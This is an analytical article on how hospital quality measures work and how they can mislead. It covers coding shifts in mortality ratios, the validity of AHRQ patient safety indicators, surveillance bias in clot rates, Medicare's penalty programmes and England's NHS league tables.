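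It is less clear whether publication caused the change in coding. Canada had issued new guidelines on palliative coding in 2006, a year before the announcement, and Chong and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two. They note that palliative coding rose more at hospitals large enough to have their ratios published, from 1.67% to 3.40% of patients. But at the other hospitals, which had no published ratio to protect, it rose from 1.78% to 3.18%, about four-fifths as much. This suggests that the guidelines, or a real growth in palliative care, caused most of the increase and that publicity added a little.

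The effect was uneven across hospitals. Of the 84 hospitals with published ratios, six had ratios at least ten points worse when the researchers included palliative patients. Those six used palliative care as a main diagnosis about three and a half times as often as the model predicted, compared with 1.4 times at the others. A small average distortion can therefore hide large ones at a few hospitals, which is a particular problem because the ratio is meant to identify individual hospitals.

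### From pneumonia to sepsis

Coding can also make a whole country's care appear to improve. A patient with severe pneumonia may develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. A coder can record either condition as the main diagnosis and the other as secondary.

Suppose 80 of 1,000 pneumonia patients die (8%), and 200 of 500 sepsis patients die (40%). Coders then move 100 of the sickest pneumonia patients, including 30 who died, into the sepsis group. Pneumonia now has 50 deaths among 900 patients (5.6%), and sepsis has 230 among 600 (38%). Both death rates have fallen, although the same 280 people died.

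Peter Lindenauer of Baystate Medical Center and his colleagues studied American hospital records from 2003 to 2009. Admissions for pneumonia fell by 27% and deaths among those patients fell by 28%, according to a 2012 report by MDedge, a medical news service. Over the same years, more patients entered hospital with a main diagnosis of sepsis or respiratory failure and a secondary diagnosis of pneumonia.

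When the researchers combined the three groups, the death rate hardly changed, and whether it rose or fell depended on the adjustment. Adjusted for age and sex, it rose by about 6%. After further adjustment for other recorded illnesses, it fell from 8.3% to 7.8%. The billing records cannot show whether American pneumonia patients had become sicker and were getting better care, or hospitals had become better at recording their illnesses.

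*Mortality Reduction among Pneumonia Patients Still Substantial* compares 2005 with 1993. The adjusted odds of death halved among patients with pneumonia as the main diagnosis, and fell by 30% when sepsis and respiratory failure were included. Care probably improved in those years, but by much less than the pneumonia figures alone suggested. That earlier gain is compatible with Lindenauer's finding that little changed after 2003.

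These studies rely on the same kind of codes whose reliability is in doubt. A better test compares the codes with something that coders do not control. Rhee, Murphy and colleagues (2015) did this in *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates*, which covered patients with suspected infections between 2005 and 2013. They identified organ failure from blood tests and treatment, such as a rise in creatinine (a sign of failing kidneys) or at least two consecutive days on a ventilator. They then checked what share of these patients also had the matching code each year. If that share rises, patients look sicker in the coded data even when they are not. They concluded that better coding had biased estimates of how common and how severe sepsis was becoming.

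Francis asked for a comparable safeguard in England, with independent auditors regularly checking the data that trusts submit before regulators or the public rely on any measure calculated from it.

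## Do patient safety indicators count the harms they name?

Patient safety indicators, like mortality ratios, depend on coded records, but they are easier to check. A mortality ratio doesn't identify which deaths were excessive. An indicator flags particular patients for a particular harm, so a reviewer can check a flagged patient's notes to see whether she had, for example, the blood clot recorded in her billing codes.

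Reviewers who do this for enough patients can estimate the indicator's positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases in which the harm did occur. To measure its sensitivity, the share of real cases that it flags, they also have to search the notes of unflagged patients for clots the indicator missed.

### Wrong flags and missed harms

An indicator can have a high predictive value and a low sensitivity. Suppose 100 of 10,000 surgical patients suffer a complication, and the indicator flags 50 patients:

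| | Had the complication | Did not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 55 | 9,895 | 9,950 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

If an indicator flags 50 patients, 45 of whom had the harm it names, and 100 patients had that harm in all, its predictive value is 45 / 50, or 90%, and its sensitivity is 45 / 100, or 45%. A hospital that checked only the flagged cases would think the indicator was excellent and would not find the 55 harmed patients it missed.

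The rate a hospital reports depends on both figures:

*Flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity ÷ positive predictive value*

Here that is 100 × 0.45 ÷ 0.9, or 50 per 10,000. The two kinds of error can also cancel out in the total. If sensitivity and predictive value were both 50%, the indicator would flag 100 patients, the correct number, but half of them would be the wrong people. That might be good enough for estimating a national rate, but it would be of little use to a surgeon who wants to learn from her own cases.

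Errors in the indicator distort hospital comparisons most when they vary between hospitals. If the indicator catches 45% of complications everywhere, the hospital with the most complications still has the highest rate. But suppose two hospitals each have 100 complications per 10,000 patients, and the indicator catches 45 at the first and 70 at the second, where coders are more thorough. At about the same predictive value, it flags 50 patients at the first and 78 at the second, so the second hospital's rate is 56% higher because of its better records.

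### What reviewers found in the notes

In 2016 Winters and colleagues published a systematic review in *Medical Care* of studies that had checked the indicators against patients' notes. The review also covered hospital-acquired conditions, a similar set of measures used by Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Winters and colleagues proposed that a measure should reach 80% on either predictive value or sensitivity before anyone uses it for public reporting or payment. According to Relias Media's *Usefulness of Quality Measures Questioned, May Be Misleading*, the 80% threshold came from research on how confident a doctor needs to be before making a clinical decision.

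Only five measures had the three or more studies needed for a pooled estimate: collapsed lungs, bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes into large veins), bleeding after surgery, blood clots and accidental cuts. Only the measure of accidental cuts passed, on predictive value alone, and the results of the studies behind that finding varied considerably. Coding errors were the most common reason that codes and notes didn't match.

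One trade article reported the review under the headline *Study finds only 1 in 21 quality measures valid*, which is harsher than the evidence supports. Most of the 21 had too few studies to pool, so they neither passed nor failed. Two of those that failed had confidence intervals that included the 80% threshold. *Geriatric Patient Safety Indicators Based on Linked Administrative Health Data*, a research proposal that cites the review, gives their pooled predictive values as 78.6% for bleeding (95% interval 73.2% to 84.1%) and 63.5% for clots (44.3% to 82.7%). The more serious criticism is that the indicators had been in use for more than a decade and researchers had hardly tested most of them.

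*Navigating a ship with a broken compass* (Hefner, Huerta and colleagues, 2016) examines an American medical centre with six hospitals, where reviewers reversed 185 of 657 patient safety indicator flags and upheld the other 472 (72%). In seven categories, the predictive value (the share of flags upheld) was below 75%.

*Validity of 16 AHRQ Patient Safety Indicators to identify in-hospital complications*, by Havranek, Rüter and colleagues, gives the most detailed evidence on why flags are wrong. It covers a random sample of flagged cases from nine Swiss hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Five doctors and two quality managers carried out 1,245 reviews, including 182 second readings to test whether reviewers agreed, which they did 93% of the time. The reviewers confirmed 802 of the 1,063 different cases, or 75%.

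That average means little, because the researchers sampled rare and common indicators in similar numbers. Results for individual indicators ranged from 18% to 99%, and the table gives eight of them. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, shows what the predictive value would have been if the hospitals could have screened out every condition patients already had on arrival.

| Indicator | Flags reviewed | Confirmed | Predictive value | Wrong flags: already present on arrival | Predictive value without those |
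|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI 06 Collapsed lung | 69 | 68 | 99% | 0 | 99% |
| PSI 10 Kidney injury needing dialysis | 50 | 48 | 96% | 2 | 100% |
| PSI 13 Sepsis after surgery | 73 | 66 | 90% | 2 | 93% |
| PSI 09 Bleeding after surgery | 60 | 41 | 68% | 0 | 68% |
| PSI 12 Clot around surgery | 64 | 40 | 63% | 21 | 93% |
| PSI 15 Accidental cut | 35 | 15 | 43% | 0 | 43% |
| PSI 03 Pressure ulcer | 66 | 18 | 27% | 34 | 56% |
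| PSI 08 Fall with hip fracture | 45 | 8 | 18% | 32 | 62% |
| All 16 indicators | 1,063 | 802 | 75% | 142 | 87% |

### Was the patient already ill on arrival?

More than half of the wrong Swiss flags, 142 of 261, were for conditions that had begun before the patient came to hospital. A discharge record lists a patient's diagnoses together, so a computer can't tell from the list alone whether a pressure ulcer developed on the ward or before the patient arrived from a nursing home. Most of the Swiss patients wrongly flagged for a fall with a hip fracture had arrived with the broken hip.

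American coders mark each diagnosis to show whether it was present on admission. Y means the patient arrived with the condition, N that it developed later, W that the doctors could not tell, and U that the notes are too poor to show which. The software that calculates the indicators treats Y and W as present on arrival and N and U as complications of the hospital stay. Poor notes can therefore count against a hospital even when the patient arrived with the condition.

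The marker makes the most difference for clots, pressure ulcers and hip fractures. Swiss records lacked it, as do those of many other countries that use the indicators. AHRQ's *Parameter Estimates PSI v2025* lists markers for 45 states and Washington, DC in the data the agency uses to build its models. The low Swiss figures for these three indicators therefore don't apply directly to American hospitals. But even with a perfect marker, the Swiss figure for pressure ulcers would have been 56%.

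The marker would not have prevented any of the wrong flags for accidental cuts. In 13 of the 20, the surgeon had noticed the cut and repaired it during the same operation, whereas AHRQ's definition counts only cuts that went unrecognised and needed another operation. In 15 of the 19 wrong flags for bleeding, the patient did bleed but didn't need surgery for it, and the repair code that triggered the flag was for something else. These patients had a complication, but a milder one than the indicator is meant to count.

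Accidental cuts were the only measure that passed Winters and colleagues' test. Havranek and colleagues found a much lower predictive value for this measure than earlier studies had. They suggest the difference may be due to changes in AHRQ's definitions since those studies, or to differences in coding and care between countries.

One Swiss result supports the use of indicators to compare hospitals. Predictive values were similar at university, private and regional hospitals (73%, 79% and 76%), so wrong flags probably didn't bias comparisons between these types. The researchers could not check whether missed cases were spread as evenly. The complications are so rare that they say they would have had to review hundreds of thousands of unflagged records.

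### Harms without a flag

A clinical registry avoids that problem, because its staff have already looked for complications in every patient's notes. Romano, Mull and colleagues (2009) tested five indicators by matching 55,752 surgical stays from 2001 with the registry of the US veterans' hospitals. The indicators caught between 19% and 56% of the complications that registry staff had found (sensitivity), and between 22% and 74% of the cases they flagged were in the registry (positive predictive value).

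These figures look poor because so few patients have the complication, even though the rules distinguish well between patients with and without it. Romano and colleagues found that patients with the complication were 65 to 524 times as likely to be flagged as patients without it, a measure called the positive likelihood ratio.

Suppose 500 of 100,000 surgical patients have the harm an indicator is meant to detect, and the indicator flags 40% of them, or 200. With a likelihood ratio of 65, it also wrongly flags about 0.6% of the other 99,500 patients, or 612, so only a quarter of its flags are correct. With a ratio of 524, it wrongly flags 76, and nearly three-quarters of its flags are correct. Any rule for finding rare harms has this problem, and small improvements in the rule can greatly change its predictive value.

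The researchers also tried alternative definitions, which raised sensitivity to between 37% and 63%, with the clearest gains for respiratory failure and reopened wounds. Predictive values did not improve. AHRQ adopted the more sensitive definitions for three of the five indicators.

Later studies found higher sensitivity for two other versions of the rules. *Geriatric Patient Safety Indicators* cites estimates of 65% for clots and 85% for bleeding. Dividing the clot figure by the pooled predictive value of 63.5% gives a flagged rate only 2% above the true one. The match is partly luck, because the estimates come from different studies, but it shows how the indicator could give a nearly correct national clot rate even if more than a third of its flags were wrong and it missed more than a third of the real clots.

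Complications can also go uncounted because of how hospitals classify admissions. Some indicators, including those for kidney injury and respiratory failure after surgery, count only patients whose admission was planned. *How Variation in the Reporting*, a notice from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, describes a 2022 study suggesting that some hospitals may classify admissions in a way that exempts them from these indicators. If a hospital classifies a patient's admission as urgent, these indicators leave the patient out of both the numerator and the denominator, even if the patient had a complication.

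### Hospitals that look harder find more clots

Studies of predictive value and sensitivity usually treat the patient's notes as the truth. The notes are a weak standard for blood clots, because many clots in the deep veins cause no symptoms and appear in the notes only if someone scans the patient.

If 14 of every 1,000 surgical patients develop a clot at each of two hospitals, the hospitals can still report different rates. One that scans patients only when a leg swells or they become breathless might find five of the 14 clots, while one that scans anyone at higher risk might find 13. If both code accurately, a reviewer would confirm every flagged clot and find no unflagged clots in the notes. The indicator would pass both checks, yet the hospital that scans more would look 2.6 times as dangerous.

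Surveillance bias arises when those who look harder for a harm record more of it. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) examined its effect on clot rates in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, using Medicare claims for 954,926 patients who had one of 11 major operations at 2,786 hospitals. They divided the hospitals into four groups by how often each one scanned for clots. The lowest group averaged 32 scans per 1,000 patients and the highest averaged 167. Adjusted clot rates rose with each group, from 5.0 to 13.5 per 1,000 patients.

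Hospitals that scan more may do so partly because more of their patients develop clots, but this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Hospitals that scanned least recorded about one clot for every six scans, and those that scanned most recorded about one for every twelve. If extra scans had only followed extra clots, this ratio should have stayed roughly level. The drop is what we would expect if doctors at the hospitals that scanned most were scanning patients with weaker signs of a clot. The comparison is rough, because the clot rates are adjusted for patients' risk and one patient may have several scans.

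Bilimoria and colleagues also compared the clot rates with other signs of quality. Hospitals with a higher score for size, accreditations and quality programmes gave patients the recommended clot prevention slightly more often (95.5% in the top quarter against 93.3% in the bottom quarter), but had higher clot rates (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8).

This part of the evidence is less persuasive than the scanning figures. Large hospitals treat sicker patients, and billing data may not fully adjust for that. The difference in prevention is also too small to have had much visible effect on clots. Across all hospitals, the rate of prevention explained only 4.2% of the variation in clot rates, and hospitals with higher prevention rates tended to have more clots.

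The bias gives doctors a bad reason to scan less, because finding fewer clots lowers their hospital's clot rate. If they did, some patients would go home with an untreated clot that might travel to the lungs. In an editorial published with the study, according to MDedge, Edwin Livingston of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* worried that high rates of prevention might mean many patients were receiving treatment unlikely to help them, because the standards rested on older guidelines that overestimated its benefits.

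Bilimoria said in Northwestern Memorial HealthCare's *Study Finds Publicly Reported Hospital Quality Rankings for Blood Clot Rates* (2013) that hospitals' clot prevention still had to be measured. Counting the patients who received the right prevention would avoid the bias, since the count does not rise when a hospital scans more people. But nearly all hospitals already scored above 90% on the existing measure of this kind, leaving little room to distinguish them.

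### The defence: a screening tool, often revised

AHRQ presented its indicators as a screen for possible harms, not a count of proven ones. The Hospitalist's *Imperfect metrics are a potential problem* quotes the agency's description of them as identifying "potential" complications, and accepts them as a way for hospitals to find things to improve. *Quantity Over Quality* describes the original release in March 2003 as a screening mechanism based on billing information. The alternative, having staff read large numbers of notes, takes so much work that most hospitals don't do it routinely, according to AHRQ PSNet, the agency's patient safety website.

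The indicators work well for choosing which patient records to read. Staff at the six American hospitals had to read 657 flagged records to find 472 real cases. If a complication affects one patient in 200, staff would have to read more than 90,000 randomly chosen records to find as many.

There is also some evidence that the flags usually mark something that matters to patients. Raleigh, Cooper and colleagues (2008), in *Patient safety indicators for England from hospital administrative data*, applied nine of the indicators to English records and compared each flagged patient with similar patients at the same trust. The flagged patients stayed in hospital longer for all but one indicator. This supports the indicators less than it seems to, because patients who arrived with a pressure ulcer or a clot would probably stay longer too.

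The defence that the indicators are screening tools answers the complaint about wrong flags much better than the complaint about missed harms. Screening tests normally accept many false alarms in order to miss few cases, because a second, better test can remove the false alarms. *Geriatric Patient Safety Indicators* notes that the indicators' rules usually favour specificity (not flagging patients who had no complication) over sensitivity (catching those who did). A hospital that reads only flagged notes will not find the cases the rules missed. Publishing the flagged rate without reading the notes also skips the second test that would justify calling the process screening.

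The other part of the defence is that AHRQ keeps correcting the rules. Its *Patient Safety Indicators (PSI) Log of Coding Updates and Revisions* (2025) lists the revisions, several of which respond to wrong flags that hospitals had reported. In 2024 the agency dropped nine bedside drainage procedures from the indicator for accidental cuts, after users found cases where the software counted a later, unrelated abdominal operation as a repair. The same edition stopped counting some bleeding in patients who had received clot-dissolving drugs, since bleeding is a known risk of that treatment.

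The 2025 edition made about 40 changes by the count of ACDIS's *AHRQ releases 2025 PSI update, containing 40 coding changes*, a trade summary. Most only add new codes, but some change what the indicators count:

- **Falls (PSI 08).** AHRQ removed fractures that happen spontaneously in very brittle bones, which it thought made up perhaps 3% to 4% of the cases counted. It also removed fractures of the bony ridge that holds the teeth, which patients usually get by biting on a breathing tube.
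- **Respiratory failure (PSI 11).** The exclusions now cover patients with end-stage heart failure and those who receive a mechanical heart pump, because doctors expect them to need a ventilator for a long time.
- **Clots (PSI 12).** The risk model can now take account of long-standing clots, through two new lists of codes.
- **Deaths in low-risk groups (PSI 02).** AHRQ took this indicator out of the software and plans to retire it. It had rested on a single study from 1989, and the list of low-risk conditions changed substantially from year to year.

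These changes should make the flags more accurate. But none of the 2024 or 2025 revisions to the clot indicator adjusts for how often a hospital scans its patients, so the bias that Bilimoria and colleagues described remains.

The indicators are also revised often, so the evidence about them goes out of date. The review by Winters and colleagues covered studies up to January 2015, and American hospitals switched to ICD-10 codes that October, which AHRQ says brought substantial differences. The indicators may now be better than the review suggests, but the published predictive values describe rules that hospitals no longer use. Each new edition needs to be checked against patients' notes.

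MITRE's *AHRQ's Patient Safety Indicators (PSIs)* (2025), a report commissioned by AHRQ and the agency that runs Medicare, recommends extending the indicators to outpatient surgery centres and removing overlaps with other federal measures. It also says that the Medicare agency is replacing them as its main tool for reporting on patient safety with digital measures and real-time monitoring. These could draw on test results and drug charts as well as billing codes, which should reduce coding errors, but they would still miss a clot that nobody had scanned for.

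## What happens when payments and rankings depend on these measures?

A wrongly flagged clot does a hospital little harm if it only prompts someone to read the patient's notes, but more if officials use the flag to set payments. Since October 2014, under the Hospital-Acquired Condition (HAC) Reduction Program, Medicare has cut its payments to the hospitals with the worst results on a set of complications. In September 2025 the British government began ranking English trusts on several dozen measures, with more freedom for those at the top and intervention for those at the bottom.

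### How Medicare sets the penalty

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, combines six measures. One is PSI-90, and the other five track infections that hospitals report to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). These are bloodstream infections from central lines, urinary infections from catheters, wound infections after bowel surgery or hysterectomy, MRSA in the blood, and *C. difficile*, a gut infection. Hospitals identify these infections mainly from laboratory results and patients' notes, not billing codes. Each infection measure compares the actual number of infections with a predicted number.

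CMS then works out the penalty in four steps:

1. It pulls extreme results in to the 5th or 95th percentile, so that one freak figure can't dominate a hospital's score.
2. It converts each result into a z-score, which is the hospital's result minus the average, divided by the standard deviation.
3. It averages the z-scores with equal weights. Small hospitals often have too few predicted infections for some measures, and PSI-90 then counts for more.
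4. It cuts Medicare payments by 1% for a year at hospitals whose average is above the 75th percentile.

Suppose a hospital has a PSI-90 of 1.15, where the average is 1.00 and the standard deviation is 0.15. Its z-score for PSI-90 is 1.0. If its five infection z-scores add up to 1.4, its total score is the average of all six, 2.4 / 6 = 0.40. If the cutoff that year is 0.35, the hospital loses 1% of its Medicare payments, or $600,000 if it receives $60 million. With an average PSI-90, it would have scored 0.23 and lost nothing.

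The cutoff is relative, so about a quarter of hospitals are always penalized. Even if every hospital halved its complications, the same ones would still pay. The penalty jumps from zero to its full amount at the cutoff.

In the first year CMS used a simpler version in which PSI-90 made up 35% of the score and two infection measures made up the rest. CMS penalised 724 hospitals that year and 758 in the second, when the penalties totalled $364 million, an average of about $480,000 each (Relias Media, *Medicare 2016 Penalties See More Hospitals Dinged than in 2015*). It penalised 769 in the third year (Kaiser Health News, *Hospital-Acquired Condition Penalties, Year 3*, 2016).

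About 54% of the hospitals penalised in the second year had also been penalised in the first. If penalties fell at random, about 22% would have been. These hospitals therefore differ from the others in some lasting way, which could be worse care, sicker patients or more thorough recording.

The programme and its 1% penalty continue under the rule for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *CMS Fiscal Year 2027 Acute Care Hospital and Long-Term Care Hospital (LTCH)* (2026). The National Law Review reports that CMS neither proposed nor adopted any new measures for it. PSI-90 very probably remains one of its six measures, since the published summaries mention no removal and the Quality Reporting Center's index (2026) lists only one page of the rule for the programme.

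CMS is also developing a possible replacement for part of PSI-90. In the same rule, CMS (2026) adopted a measure of blood clots after surgery that hospitals will calculate from electronic patient records, starting with payments for fiscal 2030. The measure belongs to a separate programme, which cuts payments to hospitals for failing to submit data, not for poor results.

### Which hospitals pay

Ravi Rajaram and colleagues at Northwestern University published a study of the first year's penalties in *JAMA* in July 2015. Their penalty list included 721 of the 3,284 hospitals in the programme. The penalties fell most heavily on hospitals with the strongest reputations. CMS penalised 62% of the hospitals with the largest teaching programmes and 17% of those that did no teaching. It also penalised hospitals more often if they had more complex patients or served more poor people.

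The researchers then gave each hospital a quality score from 0 to 8, based on patient volume, accreditations, advanced services, and results on other measures of care (Becker's Hospital Review, *HAC Reduction Program measures should be reconsidered, study authors conclude*). Of the 55 hospitals with the top score, 37 (67%) were penalised, compared with 53 (13%) of the 422 hospitals with a score of 0.

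If both sets of numbers measured quality, this pattern would be nearly impossible. Rajaram and colleagues concluded that the penalties may reflect flaws in the programme's measures instead of poor care (Medical Xpress, *Findings question measures used to assess hospital quality*, 2015). One such flaw is surveillance bias. Karl Bilimoria, a co-author of the study, had already shown that hospitals that scan more find more clots.

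The quality score has weaknesses too. Much of it reflects whether a hospital is large, accredited or equipped for transplants, and a hospital can be all of these and still have high infection rates. The researchers found that hospitals with higher scores performed better on nine of ten other published measures. But some of those measures record whether staff followed recommended steps, which they can do while patients still catch infections.

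Large hospitals and teaching hospitals can avoid penalties. In Fierce Healthcare's *CMS program to reduce hospital-acquired conditions has flaws*, Arjun Srinivasan of the CDC pointed to very large hospitals with extremely low infection rates and to large teaching hospitals with very good ones. His examples are a fair reply to hospitals that say the penalty merely punishes complexity, but they don't show that the programme compares the average teaching hospital fairly with the average small one.

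The same score also costs a teaching hospital more, because CMS takes its 1% from a total that includes extra payments for training doctors and treating poor patients. The AAMC, which represents teaching hospitals, calculated that this made these hospitals' penalties about 45% larger under the rule for fiscal 2015.

### Did the penalties reduce harm?

Penalising some of the wrong hospitals might still be worthwhile if the penalty made hospitals safer. Roshun Sankaran and colleagues tested whether it did in a 2019 study in *The BMJ*, using records of 15.4 million Medicare patients treated at 3,238 hospitals between July 2014 and November 2016. Mathias (2019) reports in *CMS penalty program not linked to hospital safety improvements* that penalised hospitals had 2.72 hospital-acquired conditions per 1,000 episodes of care, compared with 2.06 at the other hospitals.

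That difference can't be used to measure the penalty's effect, because CMS chose hospitals for their high rates. The researchers therefore compared hospitals just above the cutoff with hospitals just below it. These should be nearly alike except for the penalty, so any later gap between them is probably due to it. The researchers found no significant gap in hospital-acquired conditions, 30-day readmissions or 30-day deaths.

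The estimated effect on hospital-acquired conditions was a fall of 0.16 per 1,000 episodes, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.53 to a rise of 0.20. A fall of 0.53 would be a cut of nearly a fifth, so the study doesn't rule out a useful effect.

The design also cannot detect any effect that the programme has on all hospitals alike. Hospitals that escaped the penalty may have worked hard to avoid it, and if the threat made every hospital safer, comparing those on either side of the cutoff would not show the improvement. The study is good evidence that being penalised adds little improvement, but weak evidence about the effect of the programme as a whole.

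In *Is CMS penalizing top performers*, Bilimoria also advised hospitals to check that they weren't "simply chasing metrics" with time-consuming projects where they had no real problem. If a hospital's high clot rate comes from frequent scanning, a year of staff work on clot prevention may achieve little, and it takes time away from other work.

### The readmissions that better coding removed

A related Medicare programme looked much more successful. Since October 2012 it has penalised hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days. It initially covered patients treated for a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. The penalty can now reach 3%. Readmissions for these conditions fell, and supporters credited the programme.

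CMS judges hospitals on readmissions adjusted for how ill patients appear in their records. Hospitals began recording more illnesses for each patient, which raised the predicted number of readmissions and so lowered the adjusted rate. In a 2018 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Michigan attributed almost two-thirds of the fall in adjusted readmissions to this more severe coding.

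A year later in *Health Affairs*, Christopher Ody and colleagues attributed much of the apparent improvement to a change in Medicare's electronic claim form rather than to cheating by hospitals. Around the time the programme was announced, Medicare began allowing hospitals to list up to 25 diagnoses instead of about ten, so coders could report diagnoses they had previously had to leave out. Ody and colleagues estimated that this change alone accounted for 48% of the apparent improvement. The 48% and the two-thirds come from different methods and overlap, so they can't be added or subtracted.

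Part of the fall remains in both estimates. Some hospitals probably did give patients better discharge instructions and earlier follow-up appointments. But an evaluator who saw only the adjusted rate would have credited the programme with roughly two to three times the reduction it achieved.

### Four responses to a target

Hospitals can respond to a target in at least four ways. Each improves the published figure, but their other effects should differ.

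| Response | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Better care | Nurses give clot prevention on time | Harm also falls in a source that plays no part in the target, such as a registry or a patient survey |
| Better recording | Coders add illnesses that the notes describe | Auditors find that the new codes are right, and similar changes appear at hospitals with nothing to gain |
| Favourable recording | Coders add illnesses that the notes don't support | Auditors find errors that nearly all help the hospital, or results bunch just inside the target |
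| Avoiding risky patients | Surgeons turn away frail patients | Fewer high-risk patients get treatment, and results for everyone with the disease don't improve |

Only favourable recording can be gaming in the strict sense, and only if staff mean to mislead. The second and third responses look identical in the published figures, as the argument over Stafford's palliative codes showed, but an auditor with the patients' notes can often tell them apart.

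Auditors who compare a hospital's billing codes with its clinical notes can't tell whether it is scanning less for clots, because undiagnosed clots are missing from both. Someone would have to count the scans to find out.

Case-mix adjustment is supposed to remove the reward for avoiding risky patients, because treating a frail patient raises the number of expected deaths as well as the risk of an actual death. It fails when doctors can see risks that the model misses. Suppose a surgeon can see that a patient has a 20% chance of dying, but the model predicts 10% from coded data. Ten such patients add two deaths to the surgeon's record on average but only one expected death, so turning them away improves the record.

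New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) studied the effects by following all elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, because a surgeon can't remove patients from that group by refusing to operate. After publication, surgery shifted towards healthier patients and the sicker heart attack patients fared worse, although figures for surgical patients alone could have shown an improvement.

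### What English targets did to the records

The clearest evidence on favourable recording comes from England. From 2001 the government gave every trust a rating of zero to three stars, based largely on waiting times, and managers with poor ratings could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

Ambulance services had to reach 75% of calls about life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The number of calls answered should fall gradually with each successive minute, but some services recorded a spike just before eight minutes and a sudden drop after it. Inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" times so that they fell inside the target. Services also classified calls differently, with some labelling less than 10% of emergency calls life-threatening and others more than half.

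Bevan and Hood compared hospitals' official returns on emergency department waits with a patient survey. Hospitals reported that 96% of patients left the department within four hours in 2004/05, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had. Not all of the 19-point gap is evidence of manipulation, because patients misjudge time and the two sources may have started timing at different moments. But the gap is too large to accept the official figure without checking it.

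Some responses to the four-hour target involved no false records. Hospitals could leave patients waiting in ambulances outside, where the clock had not started. Stafford's managers took doctors away from sicker patients to meet the same target.

Bevan and Hood also describe two ways a target's design can distort managers' behavior. When officials base next year's target on this year's result, managers have a reason not to do too well. When the target is a fixed threshold, managers have no reason to improve beyond it. Medicare's cutoff has the second problem. A hospital far on the safe side gains nothing from further improvement, and one far on the wrong side gains nothing unless it improves enough to cross the cutoff.

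Even so, they didn't conclude that the targets had failed. Reported waiting times fell dramatically, and much of the improvement seems to have been real. They thought the government had done too little to check the numbers it relied on, and they recommended better auditing and making it less predictable exactly what officials would measure.

### England's new league tables

The star ratings ended in 2005. Twenty years later Wes Streeting, then Health Secretary, brought league tables back. NHS England now publishes separate tables each quarter for acute trusts, ambulance trusts and other trusts, such as those providing mental health and community services.

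NHS England scores each trust from 1 (best) to 4 on metrics covering waiting times, the experience and safety of care, staffing and money. It averages the scores and then puts trusts into four segments. According to the *NHS Oversight Framework*, it ranks trusts first by segment and then by average score, so every trust in segment 1 ranks above every trust in segment 2.

A trust's finances have more influence than its other metrics. According to NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27*, a trust in deficit can't be placed higher than segment 3. A trust with a deficit and an excellent average score of 1.6 therefore ranks below a mediocre trust that balanced its budget and reached segment 2.

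The official mortality ratio, the SHMI, appears to be one of the scored metrics for acute trusts. If so, it has little influence, because a trust's average covers 23 metrics and even a change from the best SHMI score to the worst would move that average by only 3 / 23, or 0.13. If NHS England scores the SHMI by its three bands, 99 of the 118 trusts in the latest figures would get the same score. A patient therefore can't infer from a trust's rank whether its mortality is high.

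#### How little it takes to move

In a version of NHS England's *Acute trust league table* from June 2026, two trusts tied for fourth with an average score of 1.70, and the sixth-placed trust averaged 1.74. If a trust is scored on 23 metrics and one worsens by one point, its average rises by 0.04, which is the gap between fourth and sixth place. Trusts that lack some services have fewer metrics, so each counts for more. Six of the top seven trusts were specialist hospitals, which mostly don't run the general emergency departments where many other trusts lose points.

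The segments also amplify small changes in score, because a trust that crosses a boundary moves past every other trust in its old segment. HSJ's *38 trusts move league table segment* reports that 38 trusts changed segment in the second quarter of 2025/26, although very few had a significant change in score. In the last quarter of that year, six acute trusts moved 30 places or more, according to HSJ's *Biggest climbers and fallers in trust league table*.

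NHS England publishes 95% confidence intervals that illustrate the same point. In its example, a trust's average score could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.6, and its rank anywhere from 3rd to 90th. The interval is wide because the trust performs unevenly across metrics, so in effect it shows how much the rank depends on which metrics officials chose.

This kind of unevenness is normal. The King's Fund, a health policy charity, found no consistent relationship between a trust's rank on emergency waits and its rank on waits for planned treatment or a cancer diagnosis. A single rank averages out these differences and combines hospitals that one trust runs on different sites. Someone who needs a cancer test would learn more from the cancer figures alone, which NHS England also publishes.

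In November 2026 the Health Foundation, another charity, published its own analysis of the latest acute results. Its *Snakes and ladders* (2026) examines the tables' strengths and design flaws. According to a summary by the TRFT Library and Knowledge Service (2026), it identifies five problems and concludes that NHS England needs to construct the tables more simply and consistently to give a meaningful picture. *'Rating the rankings'* (2026), from the economics consultancy CEPA, comes with a dashboard where readers can re-rank trusts by adjusting for the trusts' circumstances, scoring them all on the same metrics, or using only the metrics that matter directly to patients.

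NHS England has corrected one flaw that remains in Medicare's programme. In the first year it set segments by quartile, so a quarter of trusts had to be in the bottom segment however well they all performed, according to official notes reprinted by the West Bridgford Wire. For 2026/27 it has switched to statistical thresholds, which it says will make improvement easier to track.

At the same time, NHS England raised the number of metrics for acute trusts from 23 to 35, according to Patient Safety Learning. Each metric now moves the average less, which should make ranks a little steadier. But the table is harder to understand, and a trust's rank may have changed between the two years because of the new metrics instead of a change in its care.

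### The case for publishing and paying

Stafford is the strongest case for outside pressure, because its managers took the mortality ratio seriously only when a newspaper printed it. They then examined the coding instead of the care, which also shows the limits of that pressure.

Some evidence suggests that publicity does improve services. In 2013 Bevan and Deborah Wilson compared England with Wales, which had similar waiting-time targets after 2001 but didn't publish star ratings or punish failure in the same way. Waiting times fell much further in England. But the countries also differed in other ways, including how fast their spending grew, and waiting times are easier to count than preventable harm.

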